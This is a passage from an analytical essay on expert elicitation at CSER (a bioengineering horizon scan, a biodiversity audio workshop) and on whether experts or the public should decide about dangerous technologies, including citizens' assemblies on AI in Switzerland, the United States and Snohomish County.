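Both papers are fairly open about their limits. The horizon scan paper acknowledges that Delphi methods can lend unjustified confidence to subjective judgements. Most of its participants lived in developed economies, and industry, policymakers and local communities were under-represented. The imbalance was worse at the workshop, which the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia couldn't attend. The paper also calls for future scans to include people from oppressed and marginalised groups, since so many of the issues involve inequality.

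In the questions paper, Kemp and colleagues report that nobody in the group specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance. They also admit that people in such exercises tend to prefer general questions to specific ones, and that they themselves took no particular steps to find neglected questions about unlikely but severe events. The scan's devil's advocates were supposed to fill this last gap, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

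Kemp and colleagues are nonetheless confident that a comparably diverse group would produce similar results. They didn't test this, and their horizon scan gives some reason to doubt it. Its list differed substantially from the 2017 list, and they name the change of participants as one likely cause. They also used a broader definition of bioengineering, and the science had advanced, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the participants. But only two of the 20 issues would have fallen outside the old definition, so the broader definition can't explain most of the difference. A proper test would have two separate groups work on the same topic in the same month.

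It is also hard to say how well such groups predict the future. The scan cites a review of a long-running Delphi exercise on health care, which found that 14 of 18 predictions had been accurate. It also reports that conservation scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before these caught the public's attention. Successes like these are easy to remember, so a fair assessment would also count the issues that came to nothing and the important developments that nobody listed.

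The 2020 list has had mixed results so far. Participants expected the design of proteins for chosen functions, helped by machine learning, to matter within five years, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on protein design and protein structure prediction. They expected replacement organs from pigs to take ten years or more. Surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a patient in January 2022, less than two years after the list appeared, though a single transplant is not routine use.

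### The audio workshop

Holt had much more control over the third project. In 2019 the British government asked the economist Partha Dasgupta to review the economics of biodiversity. His remit, according to the government's page for *The Economics of Biodiversity*, was to assess the economic benefits of biodiversity and the costs and risks of losing it, and to find actions that would help both nature and prosperity. Dasgupta also chaired CSER's management board, which may help explain how researchers there came to contribute.

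According to CSER's *Launch of full report of The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), Holt and Arnold contributed by inviting philosophers, thinkers and theologians to comment remotely on the non-instrumental and non-economic value of biodiversity. Economic reviews tend to leave this out. Something has non-instrumental value if it is worth having for its own sake and not just for what people can do with it. A beetle that pollinates no crops and that no tourist will ever see might have this kind of value.

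The pandemic ruled out an ordinary meeting, so Holt and Arnold used audio, in a method they named "Workshops for quarantine". They turned the result into something between a podcast and an immersive report, and shared it with Dasgupta's team. CSER's short account leaves out the number of participants, the exact questions, and whether participants could hear and answer one another. If they only recorded separate answers, the workshop was closer to a set of interviews than to a deliberative method.

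There is no sign that anyone scored or ranked the answers, and doing so would have made little sense for this subject. If a theologian thinks a wetland is sacred and a philosopher thinks it matters only for the sake of the animals that live there, they disagree about why it matters, and an average of their scores would describe neither view. A recording can keep both views, along with the speakers' reasons and how sure or hesitant they sound. But somebody has to choose and arrange the clips, and a listener can't tell how common a view was among the participants or what the editors cut. The organisers of the horizon scan, by contrast, published every anonymised score sheet, so anyone can redo the calculations.

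Holt also drew on the workshop to write a companion review paper for the Treasury. No public copy seems to exist, so outsiders can't compare Holt's account with what the participants said. It is just as hard to tell whether the project influenced Dasgupta. In a passage from the abridged Review, quoted in an article on the environmental website Resilience, Dasgupta explains that valuing nature only for its uses makes the minimum case for protecting it, and that the case would be stronger if nature also had intrinsic value. This position is compatible with the views Holt and Arnold collected, but Dasgupta could have reached it without them, and Holt's colleague Simon Beard had sent the review team an essay on the same theme.

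Six weeks after the Review's launch, Arnold and Holt (2021) publicly released the piece that came out of the workshop in *'Sunlight, but dreaming' Audio Artwork*. Most people could encounter the project only by listening to this artwork, which gave them no obvious way to respond.

### Culture as a means of change

Holt told CSER that one of the strongest themes in the responses was that culture is "an underutilized vehicle for change". This may be true, but the workshop is weak evidence for it. People who think and write about meaning for a living are likely to believe that culture matters, and the invitation had directed them away from economics. A group of farmers or finance ministers might have named prices or laws. The theme is also Holt's own summary of the responses, and there is no published count or transcript to check it against.

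In the next project, funded by the V. Kann Rasmussen grant, Holt set out to help assemble a new ecological narrative for a coming era of instability and possible breakdown. Holt described this as a use of "convening skills", which suggests a group effort. The project began with many people's views on what nature is worth, but its main published result was a booklet of Holt's own proposals for what others might believe.

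In 2025, Holt and the illustrator Phyllida Bluemel made a set of illustrations of existential risk, one of them on AI. Bluemel's staff page at Falmouth University, where Bluemel lectures, describes the collaboration as a translation of the outcomes of Holt's fellowship at CSER. By that description, the pictures present conclusions to an audience and do not gather anyone's judgement. They might start a useful conversation, but someone else would have to organise it and record what people said.

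### Who was listening

None of the three projects sampled the general public. The organisers or their contacts chose whom to ask, without a lottery or other method that gave ordinary residents a known chance of selection. Choosing people this way helps when the task is to spot an obscure laboratory technique, because most people have never heard of it. It is harder to justify when the topic is the worth of a species, because a theologian may have thought about that for longer than a bus driver but has no greater right to an opinion.

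None of the projects required decision-makers to act on its results. The horizon scan addressed researchers, policymakers and the wider public, and aimed to prompt further research and discussion. The audio piece and the companion paper went to a review team that was free to ignore them. The 80 questions had the closest links to government, since civil servants helped to write them and the paper tied them to the government's 2018 *Biological Security Strategy*. But the paper records no promise by any agency to fund or answer them.

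If the questions had any influence, it was probably indirect. In March 2022, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues advised the government on its biological security strategy in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*, drawing on their experience of horizon scanning and expert elicitation. Five of them had co-written the 80 questions, though Holt did not co-write the submission. The government published a new strategy the following year. Showing whether any of the questions affected it would require a comparison of drafts or testimony from the officials involved.

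Other people at CSER have tried methods that give participants a larger role. Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) reprinted the horizon scan alongside a chapter on ParEvo, in which a group builds, explores and evaluates branching stories about the future. ParEvo would suit Holt's interest in narrative, because participants write the stories themselves. It would not solve the problem of selection, since an exercise is only as representative as the people who take part. Governments can also ignore the resulting stories as easily as they can ignore scores.

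## Experts or the public: who should decide about dangerous technologies

In the two elicitations Holt joined, experts gave advice and left the decisions to others. The debate over whether experts or the public should have more say over dangerous technologies has mostly been among other people, and Holt doesn't appear to have taken a side. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp posted the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021, when Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp, Holt's co-author on the climate paper, was at CSER.

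### The case for democratising risk

Cremer and Kemp begin with what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they regard as the original and still dominant way of thinking about existential risk. It combines the transhumanist hope of moving beyond human biology with total utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, and strong longtermism, the view that we sometimes ought to choose whatever is best for the far future. By this reasoning, if 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, a low estimate in this literature, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives in expectation and so outrank saving a million people now.

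Few people seem to hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men, but that figure doesn't measure how many outsiders share the members' views. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the wider public's view is unknown. They object to a field that speaks for humanity relying so heavily on an unpopular view, though they don't claim that such a view must be false.

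These values matter because the definition of the risk depends on them. Nick Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, even if people live sustainably and fairly for another billion years. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a ban on some technology would cut the chance of extinction from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, but would bring a 10 per cent chance of permanent stagnation. On Bostrom's definition, the ban raises existential risk from 3 per cent to 11 per cent. For someone who doesn't mind stagnation, it cuts the risk by two thirds. Two advisers who agree on all these facts could therefore give a government opposite advice.

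The philosopher Toby Ord tries to stay neutral by defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. People would work out what that potential is in a "Long Reflection", once the world is safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell whether the world is safe until we know what we are protecting. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, so their objection applies mainly to stagnation, dystopia and other outcomes that people survive. They therefore want researchers to study how likely catastrophes are separately from the ethical question of which futures are good.

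Cremer and Kemp argue that risk estimates and policy advice also reflect values. Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years and recommends research into making advanced AI safe, instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp object that his estimate depends on speculation about systems nobody had built, and that his advice seems to assume that stopping development is either impossible or undesirable.

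Cremer and Kemp warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves cause harm. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance, including wearable "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, as a defence against technologies that could devastate civilisation. Cremer and Kemp want recommendations for such measures to pass through deliberative assemblies and then be approved by a wider pool of citizens, since citizens will bear the risks. They expect ordinary people to reject extreme measures and a varied group to judge better than a uniform group of experts.

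Their evidence that the public would favor restraint is mixed. Democracies prevent famines, and surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. But one of their examples of a dangerous overreaction is the Patriot Act, which an elected Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, so elections evidently don't guarantee restraint. The case for assemblies is better, because their members have time to hear the other side.

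### Replies from critics

Cremer and Kemp announced the paper on the EA Forum, where several funders welcomed the criticism. One commenter complained that Cremer and Kemp had asserted much of their case without arguing for it, ignored their opponents' likely answers, and not mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The last point is serious because a decision about extinction affects everyone who might be born later. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also note that democracy and legitimacy seem at first to conflict with longtermism. But experts can't consult future people either, so the objection doesn't give them a better claim to decide than the public.

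Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, make a more developed case against relying on democracy, though they are not replying to Cremer and Kemp. They start from John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons answer that people in this position would also want to survive, and that democracy may not be the best protection. A single vote hardly ever changes an election, so voters have little reason to study politics or give up comfortable errors. Politicians who want re-election favour benefits that voters will soon notice. Democracies are therefore likely to neglect existential risks, most of which are remote, improbable and technical. For this reason, Porter and Gibbons would allow experiments with liberal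 but non-democratic systems.

Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy is always best, but they don't deny that today's democracies outperform today's dictatorships. One could raise the same doubt about any system, including rule by experts. Their complaints also apply more to elections than to assemblies. A member of a 40-person assembly has a fair chance of affecting the result, hears evidence for days and never faces re-election. They suspect that randomly selected bodies would counter ignorance better than other reforms, but object that such bodies would mostly be advisory, and that a body which screened out the most ignorant citizens might do better still. That may be so, but whoever wrote the screening test would gain a good deal of power over the risks other people face.

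Some defenders of democracy appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a probability p of being right about a yes-or-no question, and p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.6, three voters are right about 65 per cent of the time and 101 voters about 98 per cent. But with p = 0.4, 101 voters are right only about 2 per cent of the time. Porter and Gibbons doubt that most voters are more likely to be right than wrong about existential risk. Real voters also follow the same news and copy one another, so their errors aren't independent. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that the theorem also applies to experts voting among themselves, and that it assumes there is a correct answer.

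### Judging facts and imposing risks

People who argue about experts and the public often confuse two questions: who judges the facts well, and who may choose which risks others bear. Suppose a laboratory wants to study a dangerous virus, and virologists put the chance of an outbreak at 1 in 10,000 a year. A neighbour who knows no biology can't improve that estimate, but the virologists' training doesn't entitle them to decide that the neighbour should live with the risk for the sake of a possible vaccine. Cremer and Kemp write that diverse groups judge the facts better, and that those who bear a risk should approve it. Voters' ignorance mainly weakens the first claim.

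Steingrüber and Baum draw a similar distinction when they ask who should set the rules for how AI systems behave. Proof that certain rules were right would justify imposing them. But reasonable people disagree about which rules are right, and even about whether a single right answer exists, so supporters of democracy instead justify rules politically, on the grounds that everyone affected had a say. Steingrüber and Baum think this works best as an argument against coercion. That argument succeeds only if an AI system's rules can coerce its users, if the coercion would otherwise be illegitimate, and if a democratic procedure could justify it when experts could not. A chatbot probably does not coerce people who can stop using it, but coercion is a more pressing worry when a technology endangers people who never chose to use it.

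Their conclusion points towards combining expert and public judgement. For example, members of the public might list the considerations that matter, and experts might add any the public had missed. Other papers make similar proposals. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), non-experts shouldn't make technical decisions, but many choices about AI, such as which goals to give a system, are choices about values. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) proposes that public institutions set general guidelines for automated decision systems and experts work out how to comply. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, want assessments of catastrophic climate risk to feed into deliberative democratic methods. Such schemes work only if the guidelines are fairly specific, because if the public asks for an "acceptably low" risk, the experts still decide what is acceptable.

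Officials and experts have a stronger claim to decide when the matter is urgent, since an assembly that meets over two weekends can't decide whether to close an airport tonight. But the assembly could decide in advance who may close airports, on what evidence and for how long.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. In the forum thread about *Democratising Risk*, one commenter wrote that people should argue against harmful ideas instead of suppressing them. Another asked whether that included ways to make biological weapons. Hardly anyone would want those methods published, but an assembly doesn't need to see them to judge whether a type of research should go ahead. Secrecy also makes it easier for specialists to avoid scrutiny of their work.

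In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Holt's former colleagues Avin, Sundaram and others told a parliamentary committee that expert elicitation helps to identify extreme risks. They also urged it to consider how policies on these risks could be legitimate and win genuine support. They cited the climate paper that Holt co-wrote, but Holt was not an author of the evidence.

### Does collective intelligence reduce risk?

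If groups in general became better at judging facts, it might matter less which group was in charge. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, define collective intelligence as a group's ability to perform many kinds of tasks or solve many kinds of problems. They compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps the walker balance in a gust of wind or on a trembling leg. Governments and scientists have to combine scattered information in almost any catastrophe, so doing this better should reduce many risks at once.

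In experiments, small groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, from brainstorming to moral reasoning, and a single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance. Members' individual skills mattered less than how they worked together, for instance whether they all spoke for about the same time. Evidence from forecasting is more directly relevant to catastrophic risk. Methods that combine and weight many people's forecasts have consistently been more accurate than individual experts over short and medium periods. A prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, also forecast rates of epidemic disease better than extrapolation from past figures did.

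Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that most of this research concerns routine settings, and that nobody knows how far it applies to emergencies affecting millions. Prediction markets are also poorly suited to questions about extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. The results support variety more than democracy, since organisers of forecasting tournaments often group the best performers into teams, which creates a new elite.

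They also argue that decentralised groups adapt faster than central authorities during a disaster, and that top-down control may work better for preparation and recovery. This weakens the case for leaving emergencies to officials, but it doesn't strengthen the case for assemblies, because the advantage comes from many people acting and sharing information at once.

Another difficulty is that participants in an experiment usually share a goal. Yang and Sandberg point out that a school of fish finds a good course even though each fish senses different things and prefers a different direction. But the fish all want to avoid sharks, whereas states and companies may want incompatible things. A group that gets better at solving problems may also get better at building weapons. Better collective intelligence probably reduces the risks from ignorance or confusion more than the risks from conflict.

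### Public deliberation on AI

Companies make most decisions about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Within the law, they choose what to train, which safeguards to add and when to release a model. The European Union's AI Act places some duties on them. In the United States, most states had introduced AI bills by late 2025 amid a lack of federal legislation, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Congress has still passed no law regulating frontier models. Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* observes that companies are already deciding how much autonomy to give AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, by deploying them while people debate the question.

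The EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Swiss statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random in the French-speaking regions. Of the people contacted, 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to take part for four days. The organisers chose 40 by a weighted draw that balanced age, sex, education and politics, and asked them to identify the main issues AI raises and propose responses. The members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term research funding and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. The funding proposal could benefit the organisers, although an outside association, Demoscan, designed the process. On the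 project's page, EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the organisers call the report a compass for policymakers, but no Swiss authority appears to have promised to follow it.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger forum the same month with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States discussed how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Stanford's method measures opinions before and after discussion and doesn't ask participants to agree on proposals. In two earlier forums with 1,500 people from six countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, participants were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. The lab presented the 2025 results as a way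 for companies to develop products "responsive to public opinion", but each company decides how far to respond, and the guiding questions assumed that companies would build agents.

A third exercise, described in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, was much more local. Over three weekends in spring 2026, 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent about 40 hours on recommendations for the county administration's own use of AI. The county can act on these without persuading a company or a national legislature, so they are more likely to be useful than most such recommendations. But they concern a far smaller question than whether to build dangerous systems.

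### How the two kinds of exercise compare

The Swiss assembly was about the same size as the groups in Holt's two elicitations, but a weighted lottery picked its members, whereas a small panel picked the experts. A lottery can still produce an unrepresentative group by chance. If half of a population holds some view, the share in a simple random sample of n people has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is about 8 percentage points for 40 people and 2 for 503. People can also refuse to take part, and the 177 Swiss volunteers were 2.5 per cent of the original 7,000. Of these volunteers, 49.2 per cent had degrees, compared with 44 per cent of survey respondents. The weighted draw reduced this to 37.5 per cent, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as confidence in speaking. Geography is a bigger problem, because advanced AI could harm people everywhere, and 40 residents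 of Switzerland can't consent on behalf of people in other countries.

Experts know more, especially about obscure technical issues like those in the horizon scan. Members of the public can learn enough in four days to weigh the options they are shown, but they are unlikely to notice what a briefing leaves out, so whoever chooses the briefing has a lot of influence. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that a general commitment to deliberative democracy doesn't settle which questions about AI suit an assembly. Trade-offs between safety, privacy and convenience suit one better than estimates of how likely a model is to escape control. Deliberation can at least be studied with control groups, which the horizon scan lacked. In an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, the Stanford lab compared 202 participants from across the United States and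 52 from Colorado with control groups.

Neither kind of exercise obliged anyone to act. Technology companies took part in the Stanford forum, as civil servants had in the 80 questions, so people with some power at least heard the results and also helped set the agenda. In the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, researchers recommend a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the United Kingdom. A permanent body could check what happened to its earlier advice, but ministers could still ignore it unless the law required them to reply. In the Swiss survey, 31 per cent of respondents wanted the national government to have the main responsibility for governing AI, and 27 per cent didn't know who should. Only 6 per cent chose the technology companies, which currently make most of the decisions.
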